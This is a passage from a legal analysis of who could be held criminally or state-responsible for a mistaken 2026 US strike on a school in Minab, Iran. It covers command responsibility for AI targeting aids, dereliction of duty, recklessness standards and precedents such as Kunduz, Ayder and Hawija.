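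Other writers have proposed strict liability, under which a court could convict without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy reject this because it would remove the fault requirement from some of the gravest crimes and would need a new treaty, which states are unlikely to agree on. They argue that their own approach needs only flexible judges. It would also give people less reason to stay ignorant, because a procurement officer who never asked about test results could no longer use that as a defence.

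The lack of an underlying crime is still a serious problem for the proposal. Under existing law, a negligent commander is guilty because he failed to stop someone else who had a guilty mind. If the subordinate is a program, nobody below the commander has a guilty mind, and his negligence is the only fault in the case. A court would then be punishing careless killing as a war crime. That may be a good idea, but it is a larger change than applying an old doctrine to a new technology, and states ought to decide on it openly.

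Control is also a difficulty. A programmer may greatly influence which buildings the software recommends but usually cannot stop a strike or discipline the officer who approves it. Scharf and Bazzy cite Guido Acquaviva, who noted in 2023 that Article 28 is about human superiors and human subordinates, which complicates its use for autonomous weapons and may leave a gap in responsibility. Scharf and Bazzy think judges can fill such gaps. But the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and Scharf and Bazzy describe AI systems as "analogous to subordinates". They could reply that command responsibility is a way of attributing crimes, not defining them, but defence lawyers would certainly contest that.

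They also concede that "should have known" is hard to apply when nobody can see how a system reaches its outputs. Minab raises almost the opposite problem. Maven apparently ranked a building under the label that people had given it, so on the public evidence the "digital subordinate" worked roughly as its users had set it up to work. A court that focused on how the software was supervised might pay too little attention to the record containing that label.

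West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that the existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are enough without adaptation. She thinks the main task is to give commanders what they need before they rely on an AI system: predictable behaviour, training and discipline. She develops the idea of "appropriate care" from a non-binding American declaration on military AI, which 54 states had endorsed when she wrote. She argues that such care requires conscious decisions about each use of a system, informed by what the system does, the user's training, the target and its surroundings, and the law.

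This is a sensible description of what a careful officer should know. West is right that a state can answer for its forces without a new doctrine. Her confidence in command responsibility seems less justified, because the doctrine provides little accountability when honest people make a mistake together. Scharf and Bazzy are right about that gap, but "digital subordinates" are a doubtful way to fill it. The duties they propose to test, monitor and stop a system would work quite well as military regulations, which an officer could break without being a war criminal.

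### Dereliction of duty

American military law already punishes officers for breaking such duties under Article 92(3) of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which makes dereliction of duty an offence. According to Just Security, a prosecutor must prove that the accused had a duty, that he knew or should have known of it, and that he wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. "Should have known" here refers to the duty itself, so an officer whose job is to re-verify old records cannot defend himself by saying that he never read his job description.

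Charging an officer with neglect of duty at a court-martial avoids most of the obstacles to command responsibility. The prosecutor does not have to prove that a subordinate committed a war crime or that anyone intended to hit civilians. If an officer had a duty to have the Minab record checked and neglected it, a court-martial could convict him even if he sincerely believed that the building was military. Just Security considers this a more realistic way to hold individuals accountable than the Rome Statute, and the Čelebići judges also thought that a commander's failure to keep himself informed should be handled as a disciplinary matter.

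The prosecutor still has to connect a particular duty with a particular person. The most obvious person to investigate is whoever approved a flagged site for the strike list. If the rules for overriding an alert required a new check, skipping it would look like neglect. If they let a senior officer accept the risk, he could say he used a power the rules gave him, and the case would depend on whether he gave the matter any real thought.

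The people who maintained the record may have a better defence. If their superiors told them to put missiles and mobile targets first, they were following orders when they left a naval compound until later. Even the 2019 analyst's responsibility depends on the rules for reporting a concern. If the only procedure was to make a note in the tool, the analyst may have done everything the job required, and investigators should ask whose duty it was to create a better procedure.

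Dereliction is also a modest charge for an attack that killed more than 150 people. It applies to minor failures as well as disastrous ones. Commanders generally decide whether to bring it, and they can choose something milder, as they did with reprimands and retraining after Kunduz. The charge applies only to people in uniform, so it does not cover a civilian analyst at the DIA or the defence secretary who cut the civilian-harm teams.

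## Intent and recklessness when no one person knows everything

An officer can be guilty of dereliction through carelessness, but most war crimes require a worse state of mind. After a mistaken attack on civilians, prosecutors usually have to show at least that someone realised the target might be civilian and went ahead anyway. At Minab, the people who had reason to suspect the building was a school were apparently not those who approved the strike.

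### What "wilfully" means

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a grave breach, one of the most serious kinds of war crime, if the attacker acts "wilfully" and kills or badly injures someone. The treaty does not define "wilfully". In its commentary, the ICRC interprets it to cover an attacker who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It does not cover someone who never thought about the consequences, which is negligence.

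Trial judges at the ICTY adopted this reading in December 2003, holding that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. They convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at the people of Sarajevo for almost two years. His conviction did not depend on recklessness, since the majority found that he had meant to terrorise civilians.

The judgment is less clear about mistakes. The judges also wrote that a prosecutor must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" of the victims' civilian status and, in cases of doubt, that no reasonable person could have taken them for combatants. An officer who honestly but very unreasonably mistook a school for a barracks might be guilty under that passage even though he never saw the risk and so was not reckless.

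Recklessness has more than one meaning. American lawyers usually define it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. Many continental European courts use a stricter concept, *dolus eventualis*, which also requires the person to have accepted that the harm might occur. Suppose an officer thinks there is one chance in ten that a building is a clinic and bombs it although he could easily have waited. He is reckless in the American sense even if he hopes it is a barracks. A continental court might acquit him of an intentional crime if he trusted that no harm would result.

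The International Criminal Court would almost certainly acquit the officer. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or knows that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges were at first inconsistent about how much foresight this requires, but in 2014 its appeal judges described it as virtual certainty. The crimes that best fit Minab, including one for attacks on buildings dedicated to education, also require the attacker to direct the attack "intentionally". Article 32 excuses mistakes of fact that remove intent, so the officer's honest belief that he was striking a barracks would probably be enough to acquit him.

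The choice of standard can therefore decide a case. After the Kunduz hospital strike, US Central Command ruled out a war crime because it found no intent. Under the *Galić* standard, investigators would still have had to ask whether anyone was reckless.

### Courts that could try Americans

| Court | Could it try those responsible for Minab? | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Not at present: neither the United States nor Iran is a member | Intent and knowledge |
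| American court-martial | Yes, if they are in uniform | Depends on the charge; culpable negligence for involuntary manslaughter |
| American federal court | Yes, but the War Crimes Act fits badly | Depends on the charge |
| Iranian court | In practice, only in their absence | Set by Iranian law |
| Court in another country | Possibly, if a suspect travels there | Set by that country's law |

The ICTY has closed, so the *Galić* standard is now only a precedent that other courts may follow. Iran could accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction by a declaration covering past events, but this would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, whom the UN mission has accused of crimes against humanity. The UN Security Council could refer the situation to the court, but the United States could veto the referral.

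The War Crimes Act covers grave breaches of the Geneva treaties that the United States has joined, which do not include Additional Protocol I. It also includes a few articles of the 1907 Hague Regulations, but these were written for sieges and bombardments of towns and fit a mistaken missile strike poorly. This is probably why the four former Army advisers doubted that any criminal statute covered a reckless attack of this kind.

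A court-martial could avoid the argument about war crimes by trying the accused for ordinary military offences. Involuntary manslaughter requires an unlawful killing through "culpable negligence", which is worse than simple carelessness but does not require the accused to have known of the danger. The Air Force brought this charge against two pilots in 2002, after one of them mistakenly bombed Canadian troops near Kandahar, killing four. It later dropped the charge and gave the pilot who had released the bomb a reprimand and a fine for dereliction of duty. The charge is therefore legally available for a mistaken strike, but American commanders have been reluctant to use it.

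### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran is the only official body to have publicly found recklessness at Minab. The UN Human Rights Council set up this panel of experts in 2022, and the panel reported on 17 September 2026. Gulf News' *US attacks on Iranian school, sports complex may be war crimes* lists the mission's evidence as interviews with 73 people, satellite images, photographs, videos and material from specialists. The American government did not answer the mission's requests in June for information and meetings.

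The mission concluded that the United States had attacked the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It used the standard of proof "reasonable grounds to believe", which is far below what a criminal court needs to convict. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the mission acknowledged that it had neither answers from the United States nor the full results of the Pentagon's inquiry.

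The first of the mission's several kinds of evidence was how obvious the school was. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* lists murals for children on the outside walls, school signs and playgrounds, all publicly visible before the strike. Satellite images also appear to show children gathered in the courtyard. Taken alone, this evidence supports negligence, because it strongly indicates that a careful planner would have found the school but does little to show what any planner had noticed.

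The second was that the United States had neither updated its databases nor verified that the building was military. Again, failing to check is different from realising that something may be wrong, but a planner who knows that nobody has looked at a building for seven years also knows that its label may be out of date. The mission's inference is fairly persuasive if the planners saw how old the imagery was, but it is not publicly known whether they did.

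Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely* reports that the mission also cited public statements by American leaders, in which it saw a "deprioritization of civilian harm mitigation" and of compliance with the law. Early in the war, Hegseth had spoken of doing away with "stupid rules of engagement". Such remarks may help explain why staff skipped checks, and a court could use them as evidence that he was indifferent to risks he knew about. They do not show that he or anyone else knew of a risk to this building.

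None of this identifies a person who was aware of the risk. The best public evidence of awareness is probably CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings about old Iranian data. That evidence would be stronger if the warnings were attached to individual sites and a senior officer had to override each one.

### The missing commander

The Straits Times, reporting the mission's findings, described intelligence about a senior Iranian commander. That intelligence is hard to reconcile with the account of a stale record, but Common Dreams quotes the same mission as also blaming "outdated targeting data".

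An old record may have put the building on the list, and a later report about a commander may have raised its priority. The report may instead have concerned the naval base next door, and planners may have treated the whole compound as one target. No public evidence shows who supplied the report or when.

The difference matters for intent. A building's use can stay the same for decades, but a person may leave within the hour. Anyone acting on such a report would therefore need fresh information about the site, and might well have seen the school while getting it. But the report could also have made planners more confident that the building was military, and so less likely to have been aware of a risk.

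What the planners believed could even change the crime. If they knew the building was a school but thought a commander was inside, the commander would have been a lawful target, and the question would have been whether the expected deaths of children were excessive. No public evidence suggests that they knew it was a school. Prosecutors would still need to establish which report the planners relied on before saying what risk anyone had accepted.

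### The American response and the legal criticism

The White House said that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department gave the findings no credibility because it considers the council biased. The Pentagon told reporters that its own investigation was still under way. None of the three said whether anyone had noticed that the records were old. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but the mission did not allege that the attack on the school was intentional.

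Some lawyers unsympathetic to the American position also found the reasoning weak. The Opinio Juris post calls the war an act of American and Israeli aggression and expresses no doubt that both countries committed war crimes in it, yet finds the mission's war-crimes analysis unconvincing. Gabor Rona, an organiser of the April letter that had raised the possibility of a reckless war crime, made the milder complaint in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

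The mission's choice of crime is also open to challenge. It found reasonable grounds for "launching an indiscriminate attack", but also found that the missiles hit the intended building. An accurate strike on a misidentified building looks more like a mistaken direct attack than an indiscriminate one. Rona's earlier definition of indiscriminate attacks could support the mission, because it includes attacks not directed at a "known" military objective. On that definition, precision does not make a strike lawful if the attackers do not know what the building is. But planners who trusted the database would say that they believed they knew what it was and were mistaken.

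Additional Protocol I makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The mission's version of the crime is broader and matches the ICRC's list of war crimes under customary law. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime.

Amnesty International (2026) had been more cautious in March. It said one possible conclusion was that an indiscriminate attack had been launched recklessly, depending on facts that investigators still had to establish.

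Divided information matters less in the mission's other American case, an attack on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd on the same day. The mission concluded that the weapon scattered tungsten pellets too widely for use in a residential area, whatever the intended target. Whoever chose the weapon would presumably have known how it worked without information from another office. Central Command denies carrying out the strike.

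### Adding minds together

The mission's finding attributes both awareness of the risk and the launch of the missiles to "the United States", which is a reasonable way to describe a government's conduct. But criminal courts try individuals, and a crime of recklessness generally requires the same person to be aware of the risk and take part in the act. If an analyst suspects in 2019 that a building is a school, and a general who has heard nothing of this approves a strike on it in 2026, the analyst's knowledge and the general's act cannot simply be combined to make either of them reckless.

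Courts have faced a similar problem with companies. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and accepted that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. English law took the opposite approach after 193 people died that same year when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. An official inquiry found fault from the crew to the boardroom, but the manslaughter case against the company failed in 1990 because the judge would not let prosecutors combine several people's failings.

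The American approach works only because there is a company to convict. It did not make any individual cashier guilty of what the whole bank knew. International criminal courts cannot try an army, so a prosecutor who adds up everyone's knowledge has no defendant to attribute it to. The court has to consider each person's position separately.

**The analyst who knows but does not decide.** An analyst who sees that a barracks has become a school and leaves a note has not attacked anything. He may have broken a duty to report his concern properly, which is a disciplinary matter. His position is more serious if he learns that the building is on that night's strike list, could easily stop the strike and says nothing. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that he had a legal duty to speak, and could not simply charge him with helping others commit a crime if everyone else honestly believed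 the building was still a barracks.

The Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. An analyst who deliberately labelled a school as a barracks so that a commander would bomb it would be using the commander's ignorance to commit the crime, so that ignorance would not protect the analyst.

A commander who decides on a strike is not reckless if nothing suggested to him that the building might be civilian, however poor the process beneath him. His strongest evidence would be a complete and recent target folder that turned out to be wrong. An old folder helps him less, because if he noticed its date, he could have seen the risk. If he didn't notice it, he was careless, and only the looser passage in *Galić*, about what an attacker should have been aware of, might make that a war crime.

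The hardest case, and the closest to what CNN's sources describe, is a manager who knows only in general that the records are stale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 targets on a first day's list rest on old records, and that 2 percent of such records are wrong. A manager who sends all 300 forward can expect six mistakes, and the chance of at least one is above 99 percent.

The manager's near-certainty that some civilian building will be hit does not by itself make him guilty of a war crime, even if it meets the International Criminal Court's test of virtual certainty. The crime also requires him to make civilians or a civilian building the object of attack, and knowing that mistakes will happen does not meet that requirement. If it did, anyone who ordered a large air campaign would be a war criminal, since every campaign includes some errors.

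Recklessness suits this case better because it depends on whether the risk was justified. A 2 percent risk can be substantial if the mistake may kill a hundred children, and it is hard to justify if a recent photograph would remove most of it. The same risk could be acceptable if the targets were missiles about to launch and there was no time to take a photograph. A manager who knew the rough error rate and could have postponed the old fixed targets at little military loss, but sent them forward for convenience, would be a plausible defendant under the *Galić* standard.

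He would still have good arguments. He could say that he expected the approving officers to check each building, or that he knew the records were old but not how many were wrong. The first argument would fail if he also knew that nobody was making those checks. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a person can be aware of a serious risk without knowing exactly how large it is. But courts have little experience of treating statistical knowledge about a list as recklessness toward one building on it, and a criminal court might reasonably hesitate to start in a case where other people made the final decisions.

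### Wilful blindness

A person who suspects the truth may avoid confirming it so he can later say he did not know. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and many courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. The person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

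An officer is wilfully blind if he leaves a new satellite image unopened because a colleague has told him it probably shows a playground, but not if he leaves it unopened because he has forty other targets to review. The file looks the same in both cases, so investigators would need messages, witnesses or a record of what he had been told.

Wilful blindness is harder to prove than recklessness in one respect, because it requires belief in a high probability, and a 2 percent risk is nowhere near that even if it is substantial. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings would be wilfully blind only if they thought that a particular site was probably civilian. CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the motive, which looks more like recklessness because it suggests that the commanders wanted to save time, not that they were afraid of what a check would show.

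The doctrine also fits badly with decisions about how an organisation works. A leader who closes the office that looks for civilians near targets makes it less likely that anyone will find them, but he may suspect nothing about any particular building. Commentators in Lawfare urged the Pentagon's investigators to consider whether Hegseth's dismantling of the civilian-harm teams had helped to make the Minab attack possible, and whether the recklessness involved could meet the mental element of a war crime. The causal link seems much easier to establish than the mental element. To prove the mental element against Hegseth, a prosecutor would need evidence that he had heard the teams were catching such mistakes and removed them anyway, and even that might show only a bad policy.

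### Colonel Klein and the fuel tankers

The German inquiry into Colonel Georg Klein examined a decision by an officer who had most of the relevant information himself. On the night of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and got them stuck on a sandbank a few kilometres from the German base that Klein commanded. Klein feared the Taliban would use the tankers as bombs. Villagers had come to take the fuel. Early the next morning, at Klein's request, two American jets bombed the site. Estimates of the dead run as high as 142, many of them civilians.

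Klein had infrared video from the jets, which showed people only as dots, and an informant whom his staff reached by telephone. In each of at least seven calls, the informant said that everyone there was an insurgent. The pilots suggested flying low over the crowd to scatter it, but Klein refused. To get the aircraft, his side had falsely reported that troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein knew this report was false but the pilots did not, and Klein himself lacked the most important fact, which was who was in the crowd.

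Germany's federal prosecutor closed the case in April 2010. Klein could be guilty under the German war-crimes code only if he had definitely expected excessive civilian harm, and the prosecutor found that he had believed there were no civilians at the sandbank. The prosecutor also rejected a murder charge under ordinary law, reasoning that the law of war permitted the attack as Klein had understood it. The army took no disciplinary action and later promoted him to general. In 2021, in a case brought by a man who had lost two sons, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany's investigation had been adequate. The court did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

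The case against Klein was fairly easy to close because the German code requires near certainty. It would have been harder to close under the *Galić* standard. Klein repeatedly asked about civilians, which shows that he took care but also that he knew civilians might be there. As far as is publicly known, nobody asked such a question about the school in Minab before the strike. Being less careful may therefore give the people who approved that strike a better defence against a charge of recklessness than Klein had.

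A court can avoid rewarding them for this by looking at the risk that remained when the attacker went ahead. An honest inquiry normally reduces the risk, and an officer who gets a credible answer has a better justification for acting on it. Klein's inquiry may not have reduced the risk much, because all seven of his calls went to the same informant and the video could neither confirm nor contradict what the man said.

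## What a state and its allies answer for

A criminal court cannot convict an analyst or a general of recklessness by combining the analyst's suspicion with the general's order. A claim against their state avoids much of this difficulty because both work for the state.

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules of state responsibility in 2001, and lawyers widely regard them as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own. This includes the conduct of every state organ, from a ministry to an individual soldier, even when officials exceed their powers or disobey orders.

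Holding the state responsible for the Minab strike avoids many of the questions about individuals. The DIA, the imagery agency and Central Command are all organs of the United States, so what they did and failed to do counts as American conduct. A claimant would not have to find out which of them was supposed to keep the record of the school up to date.

Attribution does not by itself establish a breach. Some international rules require a guilty state of mind and others only a standard of care. Which one applies can decide a case, as it did when Bosnia sued Serbia over the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021) describes the judgment. The International Court of Justice did not find Serbia complicit, because there was no evidence that its authorities had clearly known that the Bosnian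 Serb forces they supported were about to commit genocide. But it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, because Serbia should at least have known of a serious risk.

### Whether a state knows what each of its offices knows

Milanovic writes that saying a state knows something is shorthand for saying that some person acting for it knows it. That person's rank does not matter, and a court need not be able to name him. But the knowledge that counts is mainly that of the people who decide on the conduct in question or carry it out. If a pilot knows that a building is a clinic and bombs it, his state has knowingly bombed a clinic, even if his superiors did not know. If the only person who knew was an analyst who had no part in the strike, it is less clear whether the state knew.

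American courts have sometimes solved this problem for companies by adding up what their employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, the bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer had withdrawn more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court agreed because, in Milanovic's summary, companies divide their work and knowledge into small parts. It did not matter whether employees handling one part knew what the others were doing.

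The best argument for treating a state the same way is that it decides how to divide its information. If each office's knowledge is judged separately, a government that keeps its offices apart will count as knowing less than one that connects them, and will find it easier to deny responsibility. Victims also have no way of finding out which official knew what.

The argument against adding together what different people knew is that the total can be a state of mind nobody had, even when each person's part was innocent. Suppose one officer knows that a building is a school, and another knows that a missile will hit those coordinates tonight. Added together, their knowledge amounts to knowingly attacking a school, one of the worst things a state can do. Neither officer knowingly attacked a school, and they would probably have stopped the strike if they had spoken to each other. A federal appeals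 court in Washington used similar reasoning in 2010 when it overturned a fraud verdict against a defence contractor because the jury had been allowed to find knowledge by combining what different people knew. Even in the Bank of New England case, the crime required wilfulness, and in assessing that the judges also looked at the bank's indifference to its duty to report.

People tend to discuss two situations together that are better separated. In one, a single official knows the whole fact, but it never reaches the people who need it. In the other, nobody knows the fact, and someone would have had to infer it from pieces held in different offices. If the Minab analyst wrote in 2019 that the building was now a school, one American official knew the whole fact, and it is reasonable to say that the state had the information. If the analyst recorded only new walls, someone would have had to combine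 that remark with other evidence, such as the school's website, and it is mostly a fiction to say that the state knew the building was a school.

Neither case shows that the United States intended to hit a school, because having information in a state's files does not establish what its officers intended.

Whether the attacking state knew what the building was matters much less when the duty is one of care. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a claimant need only prove that the state omitted a feasible precaution. The analyst's remarks are then evidence of what the state could have found out and how badly it passed information on. They also make it harder for the state to argue that a check was not feasible, since looking up a fact already in its own files usually takes less effort than finding it by satellite.

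### When the mistake comes from software

If an honest and reasonable mistake excuses an attack on civilians, it excuses the state as well as the officer, because a state is responsible only if there was a breach. Magdalena Pacholska works through an example in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*. An automated system guards a military base and flags people who approach with weapons and ignore warnings. One evening, it flags villagers carrying machetes who are walking toward the base in the dark as they flee an armed group. The commander asks human sentries to look, they confirm that the villagers seem hostile, and he authorises fire.

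Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that the state broke no rule, assuming no further check was feasible. In her view, the legal outcome depends on whether the commander did what he could to verify the target, and it makes no difference whether the error began with the machine or with the sentries. She concedes that only two rulings and the official positions of a few states, including the United States, support excusing such mistakes. Under the strict reading of distinction, the target's real status determines whether the attack was lawful, so the state would have broken the law anyway.

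Her conclusion that AI raises no special problem is convincing for the base, where one commander had to decide quickly and nobody else seems to have had better information. It is less helpful for a target list compiled over years. A commander who relies on such a list may make a mistake that is reasonable only because other organs of the same state did their work badly. A court that examined only the commander's conduct would then excuse the state because of the state's own failures. The duty of constant care should prevent this, since it covers military operations as a whole.

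Pacholska leaves open whether the law should classify wrong intelligence from an AI system as a mistake of fact or as a technical error, which lawyers traditionally do not treat as a breach. She warns that calling every AI failure a technical error would be troublesome. There is good reason to agree with her about targeting aids, because people can still check a program's recommendation before anyone fires, whereas they can do little when a missile's steering fails in flight. The technical-error excuse would be even weaker at Minab, because Maven apparently processed the old label as designed.

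### The bombs on the Ayder neighbourhood

International rulings that hold a state responsible for a mistaken air strike are rare. One of the few arose from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which agreed in their 2000 peace treaty to let the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission decide what each owed the other. The facts of the case come from the commission's *Partial Award* on the war's central front.

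On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four aircraft, one after another, to attack the airport and its defences at Mekele, in northern Ethiopia. The first strafed the airport, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about 5 p.m. the third dropped cluster bombs on a school and the houses around it in the Ayder neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said that these bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

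Eritrea admitted one accidental bombing of the neighbourhood. Ethiopia said there had been two, an hour apart, and that two aircraft could hardly have hit the same wrong place by chance. The commissioners accepted that there had been two, partly because a man who saw the first bombing was injured in the second. They still did not believe that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. Eritrea had strong reasons to use its few aircraft against the airport, and nothing to gain from starting an exchange of attacks on towns with a stronger air force. The two aircraft might have hit the same wrong place because their aiming computers contained the same wrong data, or because the fourth pilot aimed at the smoke from the third aircraft's bombs.

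The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission then applied Article 57. It accepted Eritrea's choice of target and weapons. It also accepted the use of inexperienced pilots, because Eritrea had hardly any others and the law does not require the impossible. But two of the three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which the commissioners thought showed "a lack of essential care". Eritrea had also done little afterwards to prevent it from happening again. The deputy commander of its air force testified that he had questioned only the third pilot, who said he had hit his target. Nobody had questioned the fourth pilot or inspected either aircraft's computer.

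Eritrea refused to identify the pilots and supplied no evidence from them, so the commissioners never learned why the bombs fell where they did. Because Eritrea had the critical information or could have obtained it, the commissioners were entitled to infer from its absence that Eritrea had not taken all feasible precautions. They drew that inference and found Eritrea liable without naming a guilty person or identifying the error.

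The commissioners still required clear and convincing evidence, so silence alone was not enough. They used the inference from it to reinforce a conclusion that the failed bombing runs already supported. In the same award, they dismissed claims about the shelling of villages and camps for displaced people because nobody could show what the gunners had been aiming at, even though Eritrea had offered little in reply.

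The reasoning applies only partly to Minab. Two failures in three attempts suggest carelessness much more strongly than one known misidentification among more than 1,000 strikes. In other respects the evidence about Minab is better, with reports of warnings, old imagery and a lost note. The Pentagon has also withheld its investigation since April, and a tribunal that followed the Ayder award could count that against the United States. But the tribunal would need American consent to hear the case, which nobody expects.

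### Hawija: bombing on an ally's intelligence

Eritrea had the missing evidence, but in a coalition, the state that drops the bomb may never have seen the intelligence behind it. On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. An official commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager counted at least 70 civilian deaths, while the survivors' side counted at least 85.

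The Dutch knew that the building was a bomb factory. The intelligence had missed a large quantity of the explosive inside, so they did not know how much the building held, according to Rijksoverheid's *Minister Brekelmans bij nabestaanden en slachtoffers Hawija* (2026), a Dutch government statement. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the Dutch approved the strike after the Americans advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night.

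The commission's January 2025 findings, summarised in Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), describe an extreme case of divided information. The Dutch had no intelligence of their own about the target and could not verify what the Americans gave them. The officer who could veto a strike for the Netherlands had no Dutch military lawyer to advise him. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, selected and developed targets and passed them to other coalition members. Those members sometimes did not see all the intelligence even after they had bombed.

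The Dutch recognised the problem in doctrine written in late 2014 but changed nothing in practice until after Hawija. In the second half of 2015 they improved matters by placing the right people in the right headquarters, which they could probably have done in the first half of the year. This weakens any claim that they had no choice if they wanted to fight in the coalition.

Information also got lost after the strike. The next morning, as the Americans began an assessment that would find civilian harm plausible, the Dutch detachment commander ticked "no" on a form asking about suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no hard evidence. The military later said that a video taken after the strike had been overwritten because it showed nothing important. In March 2025 the video turned up at a Dutch base, and it showed that the industrial area had been "completely wiped out".

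The commission left the question of lawfulness to the courts, where survivors had already sued the Dutch state. Their lawyers argued that the military could have known that bombing a car-bomb factory might cause a huge second explosion, and that displaced people were living nearby. The state replied that a careful study of daily life in the area had preceded the strike, and that the estimate of collateral damage had shown only a very small risk, that of damage to a building next to the factory. It said it could not produce the evidence because most of it was classified information belonging to the United States. *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, published by PAX, a peace organisation that supports the survivors, reports that the judges held in an interim ruling that a state claiming to have acted lawfully must provide information to support the claim.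 They left a separate panel to decide whether the state could withhold the documents.

The Hague court had already ruled in 2022 that the Dutch bombing of a walled compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007 was unlawful. *Dutch bombing of quala during battle for Chora deemed unlawful*, a note from the claimants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the state had not shown concretely enough what information would have allowed a reasonable commander to treat the compound as a military target.

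The Hawija judges may find it harder to draw the same conclusion. A state that hides its own file invites suspicion, but a state that cannot get its ally's permission to disclose one may be withholding evidence that would help it. But the Netherlands relied on that file when it chose to bomb. If its officers saw enough to make the decision reasonable, some of them should be able to tell a closed court what they saw. If they did not see enough, it is no defence that the rest was classified. Excusing the state here would also encourage allies to classify anything embarrassing about each other's strikes.

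The case was still pending in the spring of 2026, when the Dutch government acknowledged in a note that a ruling could lead to individual compensation. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence denies liability, arguing that the bomb factory was a legitimate military target. That answers a charge of aiming at civilians, which is not the survivors' main complaint. An attack on a lawful target can still break the rules on precautions and proportionality. Metro's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports that the defence minister again refused to pay individual victims in June 2026, though the government has apologised and funded projects for the community.

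Another Dutch strike that relied on American intelligence more closely resembles the Minab strike. In March 2016 the Dutch air force bombed a building at the University of Mosul that the coalition had listed as an Islamic State headquarters, killing seven civilians. Ten years later, Dutch investigators concluded that the building had probably been residential. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* identifies the age of the intelligence as the main flaw. Central Command had last updated it seven weeks before the strike, which was within the coalition's limit.

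The ministry now accepts that the building was not a lawful target, but says that nobody in its service is to blame. The ministry found that the Dutch had no information that should have made them doubt the intelligence, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Excuses Nederland voor luchtaanval Mosul 2016 waarbij 7 burgers omkwamen*. That is a fair defence for the pilots but a much weaker one for the state, because a force that sends nobody to examine its ally's intelligence is unlikely to find reasons to doubt it.

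### Answering for help given to another state

If the Netherlands was excused because it reasonably trusted the Americans, one might expect the United States to answer for the intelligence. Under the general rule, Article 16 of the International Law Commission's rules, a state that aids or assists another's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The assisting state answers only for its own assistance, not for the whole wrong, which can affect how much it owes.

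Lawyers disagree about the state of mind that Article 16 requires. Its text refers only to knowledge, but the official commentary says that the assisting state must also mean to facilitate the wrong. Milanovic argues that any of three states of mind is enough:

- the state's officials want to help the partner commit the wrong;
- they are practically certain that the partner will commit it and will use their help to do so, and they help anyway;
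- they deliberately avoid information that would have made them practically certain.

He thinks a lower standard arguably applies to serious violations of the law of war or human rights law. Under that standard, it is enough to be aware of a substantial risk and disregard it.

None of this fits an honest mistake very well. Under Article 16, American officers who had missed the explosives at Hawija would not have knowingly assisted a wrongful act. The result might be different if they had known that a file was badly out of date and passed it on without saying so, since they would then have been aware of a risk that the Dutch could not see. For an honest mistake, a better claim against the United States would be that its officers helped plan the attack. The duty to take precautions falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so the United States could have broken it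 directly, whoever flew the aircraft.

Article 16 is also of little use against an ally that does not share information. In the International Law Commission's view, assistance requires a positive act. If an ally had a recent photograph of the school in Minab and never mentioned it, that silence would not count as assistance, however useful the photograph would have been.

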